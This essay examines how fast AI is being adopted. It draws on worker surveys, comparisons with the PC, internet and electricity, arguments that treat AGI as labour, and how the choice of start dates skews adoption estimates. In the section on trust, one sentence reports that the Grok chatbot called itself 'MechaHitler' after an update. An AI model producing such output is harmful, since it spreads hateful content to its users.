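Many workers seem to have started using generative AI for their jobs before their employers adopted AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November. Part of the gap arises because the figure for firms counts a corner shop and a bank equally. Firms that have adopted AI may also be using it lightly. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, which covers businesses in Arkansas and parts of six nearby states, most firms said they were in the early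 stages of adoption, and 34 per cent had only a small share of employees using AI tools regularly.

Informal use can still lead to formal adoption. Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, recalls that office workers in the early 2010s grew frustrated with their employers' software, signed up for Box themselves and brought it into their firms. But while use stays informal, the employer may see little of the gain. Bick and colleagues point out that workers who finish sooner without telling anyone may take the saved time as leisure.

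Estimates of work use also vary more than the tracker suggests. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 per cent of employed adults in the panel had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup-linked study in which 28 per cent of employees used AI at least weekly. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, AI's lead over the PC at work is much smaller.

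The best reply from those who expect fast adoption is that using generative AI at home may lead people to use it more at work. In Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick and colleagues report that people with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their work tasks, and they think learning to use it in one part of life makes people more likely to use it elsewhere. Computers had little of this advantage in 1984, because few people had one at home. So far, at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but fewer than 3 per cent of job tasks are ones where more than half of the people who do them use AI.

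## The case that AI should be compared with workers, not tools

The electric motor and the personal computer were useless until people worked out what to do with them, and much of the delay was the time this took. Some writers on AI think every past tool is therefore the wrong precedent. They expect future AI to find its own uses, as a newly arrived worker does, so they would look instead at how fast workers join an economy.

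The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares AGI to skilled immigrants. Experienced and enterprising people who move to a new country can start work almost at once, without anyone redesigning the economy for them first. Byrnes considers how they manage this and argues that AGI "will be able to do those things too".

Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, defines AGI as a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company, doing research or learning a new skill. In August 2025 he wrote that no such system existed, and loosely guessed that one was 5 to 25 years away. He thinks economists go wrong by classing AGI as capital, like machine tools, when it would mostly behave like labour. He expects growth in the number of AGIs to bring more customers and company founders as well as more workers, as human population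 growth does, except that the number of AGIs could double far faster. Cunningham (2026), an economist, also treats AGI as labour in standard economic models and gets effects without precedent in human history.

### Patel's argument, step by step

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, turned the comparison into an argument about the present. People often explain why firms get little from AI outside coding by saying that technology takes a long time to diffuse. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls this explanation "cope". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

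1. An AI at human level could do what a capable new employee does, including learning the job.
2. Firms hire people all the time and put them to work.
3. Such an AI would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a firm's files and messages in minutes and absorb the skills of other copies already working there. The firm would also avoid the gamble of hiring, because it could start another copy of a model it had already vetted.
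4. So AI at human level would spread through firms very quickly.
5. AI has not spread through firms that way.
6. So AI is not yet at human level, and missing ability explains its slow spread.

If the premises are true, AI is not yet at human level. The rest of the conclusion is less secure, because an AI below human level is still a tool that people have to fit into their work, and David's history of factories and offices applies to it in full. Missing ability and slow reorganisation could both be holding AI back, and the argument doesn't show how much each contributes.

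Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that nobody will find it worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task, whereas a human assistant learns both from a few corrections.

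Comparing AI with workers shortens the expected adoption lag but moves the capability date later, because today's chatbots no longer count as close to human-level. Patel expects AGI in the next decade or two. Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2030 and a ten-year lag, while another follows Patel and expects it in 2038 with a two-year lag. Both forecast widespread use in 2040. The first forecaster should see use deepen steadily through the 2030s, and can revise the date if it doesn't. On Patel's view, modest use in 2036 would be no reason to doubt a surge by 2040.

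People who accept the argument can still disagree by years about when the capability will arrive. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects responses to an essay in which Patel put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind the scenario *AI 2027*, put even odds on reaching that point by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research before then, bringing forward ideas that would otherwise take until 2032. Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn will discover the method that humans have sought for decades.

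Patel also notes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, and he puts AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower, a factor of 10,000. That overstates the gap. Four orders of magnitude below $30 trillion is $3 billion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a month earlier that his company alone expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue above $20 billion. Three orders of magnitude is closer. Patel expects revenues in the hundreds of billions by 2030, which would narrow the gap to about two.

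Even the corrected figure is weak evidence for his conclusion, since slow diffusion or low prices would also keep revenue low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does work for $1 that costs $50 when a person does it. It could take over all knowledge work and still bring in only a fiftieth of the wages.

### Does AI have any precedent?

A broader objection is that no past technology is a suitable comparison for AI. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but thinks they assume that AI is continuous with past tools without showing it. In this reading, they infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies, and conclude that it is normal. But slow adoption reflects how institutions work, and something can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before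 it. Earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, whereas AI might replace the thinking too. Taken to its limit, the argument that past predictions of upheaval failed would rule out any change larger than those already seen.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to this kind of criticism that their thesis is about how AI comes to affect society, not about sorting technologies into "normal" and "abnormal". The objection also matters less for forecasting dates than it seems to, because an adoption lag measures how slowly institutions move.

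*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence instead. Scott Alexander, a blogger and doctor, wrote this reply with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. Hospitals had to buy the prediction tools on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, install them and train staff to use them. Chatbots spread differently. Alexander cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Doctors he knows type in a treatment plan and ask what they have missed. He thinks people adopt AI at work this easily because it is general and in some ways like a person, so a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal.

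These figures count anyone who uses the tool, and the doctor still makes the decision. They are good evidence that AI spreads fast as an adviser, but they don't show much about how fast it could take over a job.

Alexander's better point is that, in the future he and his colleagues expect, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know the tools well and already use their own models. If those models speed up AI research, slow adoption by the average firm has little effect on how soon more capable systems arrive. Alexander concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories.

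### How Soviet immigrants fared in Israel

Economists have studied a case that tests Byrnes's premise that skilled immigrants integrate immediately. Soviet Jews began moving to Israel in large numbers at the end of 1989, after the Soviet Union lifted its restrictions on emigration. Friedberg (1997), in *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market*, counts 610,100 arrivals between 1989 and 1995, which increased the population by 13.6 per cent.

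The immigrants were unusually well qualified. *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union* (Eckstein and Weiss, 2001) reports that those who came before the end of 1993 had an average of 14.5 years of schooling, and half had held academic or managerial jobs. Some 57,400 called themselves engineers, while Israel had 30,200 engineers in 1989.

Weiss, Sauer and Gotlibovski's *Immigration, Search and Loss of Skill* describes the immigrants' "speedy entry into the labor force", and by 1995 unemployment in Israel was lower than when the inflow began. But many of the jobs were far below the immigrants' training, and at first they earned about half as much as comparable Israelis. Their wages grew by 6.4 per cent a year over the first five years, as they learned the local market and moved to better jobs.

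Eckstein and Weiss estimate that a highly skilled immigrant who arrived in 1990 or 1991 at the age of 30 would start at 60 per cent of an equivalent Israeli's hourly wage and reach 84 per cent at the age of 55. In their model, the market value of foreign skills moves about halfway to its long-run level in seven years, and the long-run return to foreign schooling is still lower than the return Israelis get. Sauer and Weiss, in the later published version of the job-search study, put the average shortfall in lifetime earnings at 57 per cent. The slow adaptation of imported skills accounts for 43 percentage points of that, and periods without work and poor job matches account for the other 14.

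The immigrants entered the workforce quickly but took a decade or more to find work near their skill level, and many never did. If AI followed the same path, its use would spread within months but take years to deepen.

There are reasons to expect AI to do better than these immigrants. Many of them lacked the Hebrew they needed for their professions, whereas a language model is already fluent. Each immigrant had to learn the Israeli market separately, but copies of an AI might share what one of them learns. Byrnes also has more enterprising immigrants in mind than the Soviet arrivals, who were most of a community leaving an unstable country.

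But a mass inflow of workers is harder to absorb than one skilled newcomer, who can fill an existing vacancy. Weiss, in *High Skill Immigration*, found that the arrival of so many skilled immigrants in Israel at once created a substantial excess of people in some skilled occupations. Investment caught up with the larger workforce only after some delay. Human-level AI would also be a mass inflow, so firms would have to create work for it, which could take time.

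Patel's premise about hiring also overstates how quickly firms absorb new people. Mowshowitz points out that in many jobs a new employee is not profitable for years, and that firms often hire with year four in mind. This lowers the standard that an AI has to beat.

### Licences, liability, trust and chips

An able immigrant can qualify as a doctor and then sign prescriptions. Software generally cannot, however able it is, and the European Union's AI Act adds strict requirements for high-risk uses. The doctors in Alexander's example avoided the licensing barrier because they held the licences themselves. That works as long as a licensed person stays on every case, so licensing does little to stop AI from advising licensed professionals but can stop it from replacing them.

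Liability raises a similar problem. Mowshowitz discusses the claim that nobody will let an AI file their taxes, since mistakes can bring fines or jail. He answers that human accountants make mistakes constantly, and that a prestigious firm once left the city tax off his return. He expects society to hold AI to a much higher standard than people and expects AI to meet it. The anecdote is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't settle who pays when the software is wrong, and a firm may want to know that before it dismisses its accountant.

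People seem to trust AI readily when they choose for themselves. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company took it down briefly, and Alexander notes that millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. A firm that hands over whole jobs to AI has more at stake. Patel counts it as an advantage that every copy of a vetted model is the same, but any flaw the vetting missed would also be in every copy.

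The limit on computing capacity is harder to answer, because it applies even if everybody wants AI workers and the law allows them. Unlike an immigrant, an AI worker needs chips and electricity to think. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with AGI in which the expansion of computing capacity drives growth. Patel himself later argued that computing might become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years, as the AI company co-founder Jack Clark reports in his newsletter. That would price out low-value uses, and human-level AI would go first to the work that pays most. Patel expects the shortage to end once robots build much of the supply chain.

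Byrnes doubts that shortages would last long. He argues that intelligence needs no rare materials, since the human brain runs on sugar, water and oxygen, and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. A reader of his post replied that the slowest input sets the pace, and that switching to a different kind of computer would take a lot of work that has to be done in sequence. If that reader is right, chip factories and power plants would add back some of the delay that offices would avoid by taking on AI the way they take on immigrants.

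### Reference class tennis

The two sides can cite precedents for almost any speed, from decades for electricity to years for the internet and months for a skilled immigrant. Forecasters use the term "reference class tennis" for an exchange in which each side answers the other's precedent with one of its own, usually one that suits its forecast. Even oliviahelens, who doubts that AI belongs with any earlier technology, says that social media, search and the smartphone are better comparisons than the PC, and that they took years rather than decades to take off.

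People can also pick examples to support either side of the argument over whether to trust past cases at all. Alexander cites a March 2020 column in which the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus, with "base-raters", who noted that very bad outcomes are rare. The growthers were right, but Alexander admits that a critic could instead pick a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910.

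Kokotajlo proposed a partial remedy in a 2021 post titled "Taboo 'Outside View'". He argued that people had stretched Kahneman's term to cover many different methods, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound weird. As a result, he said, all of these methods gained credibility from the evidence for reference class forecasting. He advised people to drop the term and name the method they were using.

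If forecasters followed that advice, they would have to call both "AI is like electricity" and "AI is like an immigrant" analogies. Neither is as well supported as Ove Arup's tram estimate, which was based on 46 finished rail projects. There are at least enough immigrants to give a distribution of outcomes, but that distribution applies to AI only if AI can learn a job unaided, and data on immigrants cannot show whether it can.

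## When the clock starts: dates of invention and dates of launch

Forecasters who agree on a precedent can still disagree about when it began, because no technology starts in a single year. A historian could defend any of the dates below.

| Technology | Year | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1831 | Michael Faraday generates a current with a moving magnet | Discovery |
| Electricity | 1882 | Edison's Pearl Street power station opens in New York | Launch |
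| PC | 1971 | Intel sells the first microprocessor, a processor on a single chip | Key component |
| PC | 1977 | The Apple II goes on sale | Early product |
| PC | 1981 | The IBM PC goes on sale | Launch |
| Internet | 1969 | ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, starts running | Prototype |
| Internet | 1991 | The World Wide Web opens to the public | Early product |
| Internet | 1995 | The US government retires its research backbone and commercial traffic takes over | Launch |
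| AI | 1956 | A summer workshop at Dartmouth College founds the research field | Founding of a field |
| AI | 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models | Key component |
| AI | 2020 | OpenAI opens its language model GPT-3 to selected developers | Early product |
| AI | 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Launch |

The choice of start date can matter more than the choice of precedent. David placed the boom in American factory productivity in the 1920s. In 1920 electricity was 89 years old if counted from Faraday's work in 1831, and 38 if counted from the opening of the Pearl Street station in 1882. Adding each of these lags to two possible start dates for AI gives four dates for an equivalent boom.

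| Start date for AI | Add 38 years (from Pearl Street) | Add 89 years (from Faraday) |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 1956 | 1994 | 2045 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2060 | 2111 |

If both clocks start at the beginning of research, the boom comes in 2045, and if both start at a launch, it comes in 2060. The two mixed combinations give dates 117 years apart, and the earlier date has already passed without a boom. None of these dates is a serious forecast, since even the match between Faraday and Dartmouth is loose. Faraday had a working effect, while the Dartmouth researchers had only a name and a plan. But people do mix the two kinds of date, and one comparison that did so became famous.

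### Thirty-eight years, thirteen and four

In the late 1990s, people promoting the internet often said that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television took 13, and the internet took only 4. Gisle Hannemyr tried to trace these numbers in *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003). In January 2001 he and his helpers collected several hundred examples of the claim. Most gave no source, and some people credited Bill Gates.

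The earliest example he found was a graph in a 1997 report on internet retailing by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce turned the graph into a sentence with the figures 38, 13 and 4, and within days American media were repeating it. That October, consultants writing a report for the European Commission copied the passage without credit. Politicians and advisers then used the claim in Norway's parliament and in evidence to the British House of Commons to argue that governments should support online business. But a British newspaper supplement gave the figures as 37, 15 and just over 3 years. A group of academics applied the newspaper's numbers to the whole world, and an Asian newsletter applied the original ones to Asia.

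The claim that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users is wrong whichever start date one prefers. It presumably comes from Morgan Stanley, which dated the start of radio to 1922, roughly the right year, and showed about 50 million American users in 1960. Hannemyr points out that 50 million was only 28 per cent of the US population that year, far below every other estimate of how many people had a radio. His own figure for 1960 is 149 million.

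The problem with the internet figure was its start date. The Department of Commerce counted from 1993, when a test version of the graphical web browser Mosaic came out, but companies had by then been selling internet access to the public for four years. The department also counted internet users worldwide, while the radio and television figures were for the United States.

Hannemyr rebuilt the comparison for the United States alone, mostly from census data on households. He multiplied the number of households with each technology by the average household size. The percentages in the table are his totals divided by the US population in each year.

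| Years after the start | Radio (from 1920) | Television (from 1945) | Internet (from 1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 million (15%) | 16 million (11%) | 6 million (2%) |
| 10 | 56 million (46%) | 80 million (48%) | 79 million (28%) |

Radio, television and the internet each passed 50 million users about eight to ten years after launch. The telephone took about 43 years, counting from 1878, when the first switchboard that let subscribers call one another opened in New Haven, Connecticut. The internet's 50 million users were a much smaller share of the population than radio's or television's. Counting users favours recent technologies because the population is larger. Fifty million people were 41 per cent of Americans in 1930 but less than 1 per cent of the world's population in 1997. ChatGPT's first 100 million users were likewise only a little over 1 per cent of the world's population.

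Hannemyr's corrections to the user numbers are hard to dispute, but his start dates are more debatable. He looked for the year when people had settled what a technology was for and could no longer go back. Oliver Lodge demonstrated a wireless telegraph in 1894, and for years ships and armies used radio to send messages to one another. Hannemyr dates the start of radio to 1920, when the first public station in the United States went on air and radio became a broadcasting medium. He dates the start of the internet to 1989 because the first commercial providers turned a network for academics into one for everybody. He also lists 1964, 1969, 1983, 1990, 1991 and 1993 as possible start dates for the internet, and admits there is no single right answer.

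Hannemyr's result depends on dating the internet from 1989. According to the International Telecommunication Union, about 60 per cent of Americans were online by 2002, 13 years later. Hannemyr's totals imply that radio also took about 13 years to reach 60 per cent. If the internet started in 1995 instead, it took only seven years, almost twice as fast as radio. The comparison also slightly favours radio, because Hannemyr counts everyone in a household with a set as a user.

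Starting the clock in 1995 has a different flaw, because the internet was then gaining millions of customers from existing online services. CompuServe, America Online and Prodigy had about 8 million subscribers in total in 1994, and they connected to the internet in 1994 and 1995. Even a 1989 start gives the internet an advantage. In Hannemyr's comparison, it had 400,000 users at that point, while radio and television started with fewer than ten thousand, nearly all of them people working on the technology.

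The claim persisted after Hannemyr corrected it. He keeps a list of references to his article, and the first from *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, appeared in 2004. It credited him with proving that the internet had spread far faster than earlier media. The wording came from the opening of his abstract, where he described the belief he meant to refute.

Similar mistakes kept appearing. The news site Vox published a chart showing how many years after its invention each technology was used by a quarter of people. Gizmodo objected that Vox had confused the invention of the internet with that of the web, which was invented roughly two decades later. Vox later replaced its data.

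### Why 1981, 1995 and 2022

Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey comparison also depends on its start dates, which are 1981 for the PC, 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI.

The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, from September 2024, gives a reason for each date. It uses the IBM PC because that computer had sold more than a million units, and ChatGPT because it was the first generative AI model that would eventually sell a million subscriptions. For the internet, it uses the month in which the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, shut down its research backbone and let commercial traffic take over.

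The February 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* adds in a footnote that three popular computers had already come out in 1977, and that starting there would make the PC's early adoption look slower. The footnote also says that the dates were chosen partly on the basis of ChatGPT's answers about the year of each technology's first mass-market product.

ChatGPT's answer is a weak reason for choosing a date. At best it summarizes what people have written, so it can't settle whether 1977 or 1981 is the better choice, and ChatGPT was itself one of the products being compared. The dates have to be justified by the other reasons.

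Those reasons are weak for the PC. Bick and colleagues call the IBM PC the first computer to sell over a million units, but they chose ChatGPT because it would *eventually* sell a million subscriptions. That test would give 1977 for the PC, because the Apple II line eventually sold several million machines. Historians of computing also treat 1977 as a turning point. The Computer History Museum's *Computers for Everybody* describes the Apple II, the TRS-80 and the Commodore PET as part of a wave of products that required little expertise. The online history *Microcomputers* (2025) includes evidence that hobby journalists at the time already thought something like an appliance had arrived.

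Dating the PC from before 1981 would make its adoption look slower and AI's lead larger. Anyone who thinks the three economists exaggerated AI's speed therefore has more reason to question their other two dates.

The 1995 date for the internet is weaker because it marks a change in who ran the network rather than a product release like those of the IBM PC and ChatGPT. The closest equivalent to a product launch is probably Mosaic in 1993. The internet reached 20 per cent of Americans in 1997, two years after the backbone closed, four years after Mosaic and eight years after the first commercial providers. Counted from any of these dates, the internet spread more slowly than generative AI.

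Bick and colleagues still count from the first mass-market product. They do so in the chart in *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025), slides for a November 2025 talk, and in the comparison in the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. The journal version's references still include the two histories that the working paper cites for 1981 and 1995.

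### Nine comparisons from the same two surveys

The average speed of adoption is the survey figure, 20 per cent for computers in 1984 or 45 per cent for generative AI in late 2024, divided by the number of years since the chosen start date. Bick and colleagues do not publish these averages.

| Technology | Start | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Microprocessor, 1971 | 1.5 points |
| PC | Apple II, 1977 | 2.9 points |
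| PC | IBM PC, 1981 | 6.7 points |
| Generative AI | Transformer, 2017 | about 6 points |
| Generative AI | GPT-3, 2020 | about 10 points |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 22.5 points |

Three starts for each technology make nine possible comparisons. The next table gives AI's speed as a multiple of the PC's.

| Start for AI | PC from 1971 | PC from 1977 | PC from 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
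| GPT-3, 2020 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 |

Depending on the start dates, the same surveys can be used to argue that AI spread nearly fifteen times as fast as the PC or slightly more slowly. The slower result comes from counting AI from the transformer in 2017 and the PC from the IBM PC in 1981. The PC averages use whole years, as the working paper does. Counted to the month, the PC's speed is about 6.3 points a year, almost the same as AI's.

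The start dates for both technologies should mark the same kind of event, because most of this spread then disappears. AI is between 3.4 and 4 times as fast as the PC whether the comparison is component with component (the microprocessor and the transformer), early product with early product (the Apple II and GPT-3), or launch with launch (the IBM PC and ChatGPT).

The rule needs judgment, because people can disagree about which events are alike. Shops sold the Apple II to anyone with the money, while OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to developers who had to apply. If the Apple II counts as the PC's launch, the comparable AI launch is ChatGPT, and AI was about eight times as fast. But no sensible pairing makes AI slower than the PC. A forecaster gets that result only by counting the five years from the transformer to a popular product and leaving out the ten years from the microprocessor to the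 IBM PC.

Averages that start at a component also mix the time taken to develop a product with the time people took to adopt it. Hardly anyone could have bought a personal computer in 1972, so the average of 1.5 points a year from 1971 partly measures how long innovation took. The clock should start when people can get the product if the aim is to measure how fast they take it up. Measuring how long an idea takes to reach ordinary people requires an earlier start, and the result then depends heavily on the founding date chosen. The gap between invention and launch was about 51 years for electricity and 10 for the PC. For AI it was 5 years counting from the transformer and 66 counting from the Dartmouth workshop.

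The choice of start date matters less as the record gets longer. In 1984, the PC's average adoption rate was more than four times as high when measured from 1981 as when measured from 1971. By 2003, when about 70 per cent of working-age adults used a computer, the two averages were 3.2 and 2.2 points a year. The ratio is also falling for AI. By August 2026, when 60.8 per cent of adults used generative AI, the average was about 16 points a year from ChatGPT and between 6 and 7 from the transformer, a ratio of about two and a half. In late 2024 the ratio was closer to four. The start date therefore distorts forecasts most when they rely on a technology's first two years.

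### Should AI start before 2020?

Epoch AI finds that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. It considers the objection that this count starts too late, because ChatGPT was only one product in a long line and language models as a whole took decades to catch on, and gives three answers.

First, language models before about 2020 were so much worse than today's that it makes little sense to count from them. Second, starting with GPT-3 adds only about two years, which still leaves AI ahead of the trend. Third, a start date based on the transformer is hard to interpret. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on AI products at Google, has suggested that Google's search engine, with its billions of users, was using transformers before generative AI took off.

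The second answer is easy to check. Epoch AI fitted a trend to how long household technologies took to reach different levels of use in the United States, and extended it to 2022. It then estimated weekly use of ChatGPT from website traffic. The table adds the years since GPT-3 and the transformer to those estimates.

| Share reached | Trend | From ChatGPT | From GPT-3 | From the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
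| 10% | 8 years | just under 2 | about 4.4 | about 7.4 |
| 30% | 10.5 years | about 2.5 | about 5 | about 8 |

AI spread faster than the trend from all three start dates, though it reached 10 per cent only months ahead if the clock starts with the transformer. The trend covers households and the ChatGPT estimates cover people, so the small differences in the table mean little. But starting with the transformer understates AI's relative speed. The household data start at around zero use, when people could first get the technology, so the matching start date for AI is a launch.

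Starting the clock at GPT-3 adds only two years, which is small compared with the eight in the trend, but it more than doubles the time AI needed to reach 10 per cent. A forecast of how long the next AI product will take to spread would also more than double if it were based on that time.

The first answer is the easiest to criticize, because early versions of every technology were bad. Hannemyr notes that early telephones worked over only about twenty miles and could not sustain a two-way conversation. The four decades usually quoted for electric factories also include years of weak motors and expensive power. A forecaster who leaves out the years when AI was poor has to leave out electricity's poor years too, which roughly halves its lag. Leaving them out for AI alone would make AI look fast and electricity slow only because the two were measured differently.

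If people who used Google's search engine once it had a transformer inside count as users of AI, then AI reached billions of people within about five years of the transformer's invention. That would be much faster than the PC, whichever start date is used for the PC. The comparison would then depend on who counts as a user of AI, so a start date means little until people have agreed on what the technology is.

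By Hannemyr's test, even 2022 may not last as AI's start date. He starts the clock when people settled what a technology was for. For radio that was 1920, which nobody could have known in 1910, when radio was a telegraph for ships. By the same standard, ChatGPT is a good starting point for AI as something people talk to. But if AI ends up mainly as a worker that does whole jobs unattended, as Byrnes and Patel expect, historians may date it from a later product and treat the chatbot years as they now treat radio's telegraph years.

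### Which start date an AI timeline needs

A forecaster who adds an adoption lag to the date of a new capability has to measure the lag from an event comparable to that capability's arrival. The PC reached 20 per cent of working-age adults three years after the launch of the IBM PC and thirteen years after the microprocessor. Suppose a forecaster expects a new capability in 2030 and uses the PC as the precedent. If the capability will arrive as a finished product on sale to everyone, the forecast for 20 per cent use is 2033. If it will exist only as a laboratory result, the microprocessor is the closer match and the forecast is 2043.

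Many AGI forecasts predict when a system will first exist in a laboratory. Adding a lag measured from product launch to such a date leaves out the time needed to build the product, which was about two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The opposite error is to add Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average lag, which is measured from invention, to the launch date of an AI product. This counts the years between invention and launch twice.

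## What counts as adopted: from invention to everyday use

An adoption lag needs an end point as well as a start date. The end point can be when people first try a technology, when they use it every day, or when productivity rises. These events can be decades apart, so a forecaster who confuses them can make AI adoption look very fast or very slow even if every date is correct.

One version of the error makes adoption look faster than it is by mistaking an early event for a late one. A company releases a model, or a chatbot gains 100 million users, and a commentator concludes that AI has entered the economy. Edison Research (2026) found that the share of Americans who use an AI chatbot weekly rose from 52 to 65 per cent in the three months to May 2026, an increase of more than 35 million adults. That is rapid growth for a media product but weak evidence about the economy, because someone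 who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as a lawyer who drafts every contract with AI.

The slow version of this error uses the timing of a technology's economic effects to predict when people will use it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how long diffusion takes with the nearly forty years between Edison's first power station and the productivity gains from electricity. But engineers spent part of that time improving motors and making power cheaper, which Narayanan and Kapoor would themselves call innovation. Use also spread well before the gains appeared. By 1909, about ten years before the productivity boom, electric motors made up a quarter of the capacity driving factory machines. A forecaster who applies the forty years to the number of firms using AI makes this mistake.

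### Edgerton on invention and use

The historian David Edgerton thinks his own field encourages this confusion. In "From Innovation to Use" (1999) and *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that most histories of technology cover invention and the first years of use but are presented as histories of technology in general. Readers then take the date of an invention for the period when it mattered. He points out that steam power was more important in 1900 than in 1800, even relative to other sources of power, though people associate it with the Industrial Revolution. He also notes that Germany used more horses in the Second World War than in the First, although timelines of technology for that period feature the tank and the aeroplane.

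Edgerton also distinguishes how much people use a technology from how much difference it makes compared with what they would have done without it. The economist Robert Fogel estimated that American railways added only a few per cent to national income in 1890, since canals and wagons could have done much of the same work. By that standard, the time AI saves is a better measure of its effect than the time people spend using it.

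Old tools can survive for decades beside a new one that almost everybody has adopted, so Edgerton's argument doesn't imply that AI will spread slowly.

### From trying AI to measured productivity

The table roughly orders the main measures, from trying AI to getting more out of each hour of work. All figures are for the United States in 2026.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 49% | Adults who use chatbots, February |
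| Weekly use | 50% to 65% | Adults, in separate surveys from March and May |
| Near-daily use | 19% | Adults who use AI at least six days a week, August |
| Paid use | 2% to 3% | Customer households of two banks, early 2026 |
| Any use for work | 40.5% | Workers aged 18 to 64, August |
| Share of work hours | 5.3% | Hours that workers spent using generative AI, August |
| Redesigned work | 20% at most | Workers who say AI took over a task from a colleague or contractor, July |
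| Measured productivity | about 2%, inferred | Extra output per hour if workers put all the time they save into more work |

Weekly use comes out higher than any use because the two figures come from different pollsters. The 49 per cent for any use is from a Pew Research Center survey described in Southern (2026), *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*. A month later, Ipsos reported that 50 per cent of adults had used an AI service in the past week (*Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026). Anyone who used AI in the past week has also used it at some point, so the difference must come mostly from the survey panels and question wording. Harvard's figure for any use, about 60 per cent, is higher than both, though it leaves out people over 64.

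Comparing figures from a single survey is safer. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports on a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February. Half used AI in their work, 28 per cent used it at least a few times a week, and 13 per cent used it daily. Any of the three could be reported as the adoption rate, and the highest is almost four times the lowest.

Daily use is especially hard to measure. Edelman's near-daily series, from polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, was only 8 per cent in March, before it rose to 19 per cent. But Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) had put daily use at 24 per cent in February, and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) had put it at 21 per cent in November 2025. One possible reason is that Epoch AI counts days of use in a particular week, while Pew and NORC asked people how often they use AI, and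 someone who thinks of himself as a daily user may have skipped two days last week.

The rise is better supported than the level, because NORC also found that daily use rose between April and November 2025, from 14 to 21 per cent for personal activities and from 15 to 23 per cent at work. The near-daily series cannot be extended, however, because the highest answer in the new monthly poll that Epoch AI started in October is "5 or more days" (Epoch AI, *Polling on AI usage*, 2026).

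Payment data don't rely on people's memory, since a bank can see what its customers bought. According to PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) for April, 2 per cent of the bank's households were paying for a generative AI subscription by early 2026. In the February issue, PNC reports 3.0 per cent for the richest third of its households and 0.6 per cent for the poorest third. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) puts the share at about 3 per cent of Bank of America households, with a median payment of $20.

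The two banks' figures are closer on the level of paid use than on its growth. PNC's share more than doubled in every generation between January 2025 and January 2026. Bank of America counted only 38 per cent more paying households in February 2026 than in an average month of 2024. Each bank has its own list of what counts as an AI company, which may explain some of the difference.

Payment is a poor guide to how much people rely on AI. Free versions are good enough for many daily users, and employers buy access for their staff. A company with four hundred licences appears nowhere in the household figures (Illingworth 2026, *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*). The payment figures do show that few households yet think the extra features are worth $20 a month. By comparison, roughly 25 per cent of consumers pay for streaming, according to PNC economist Brian LeBlanc (CBS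 News, *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*).

### Hours, tasks and output

Hours worked with AI are closer to what an economic forecast needs. Harvard University's tracker puts them at 5.3 per cent of all work hours in August 2026, and the time saved at 2.1 per cent. Since 40.5 per cent of workers use generative AI for their jobs, the average user spends about five hours of a 40-hour week with it and saves about two.

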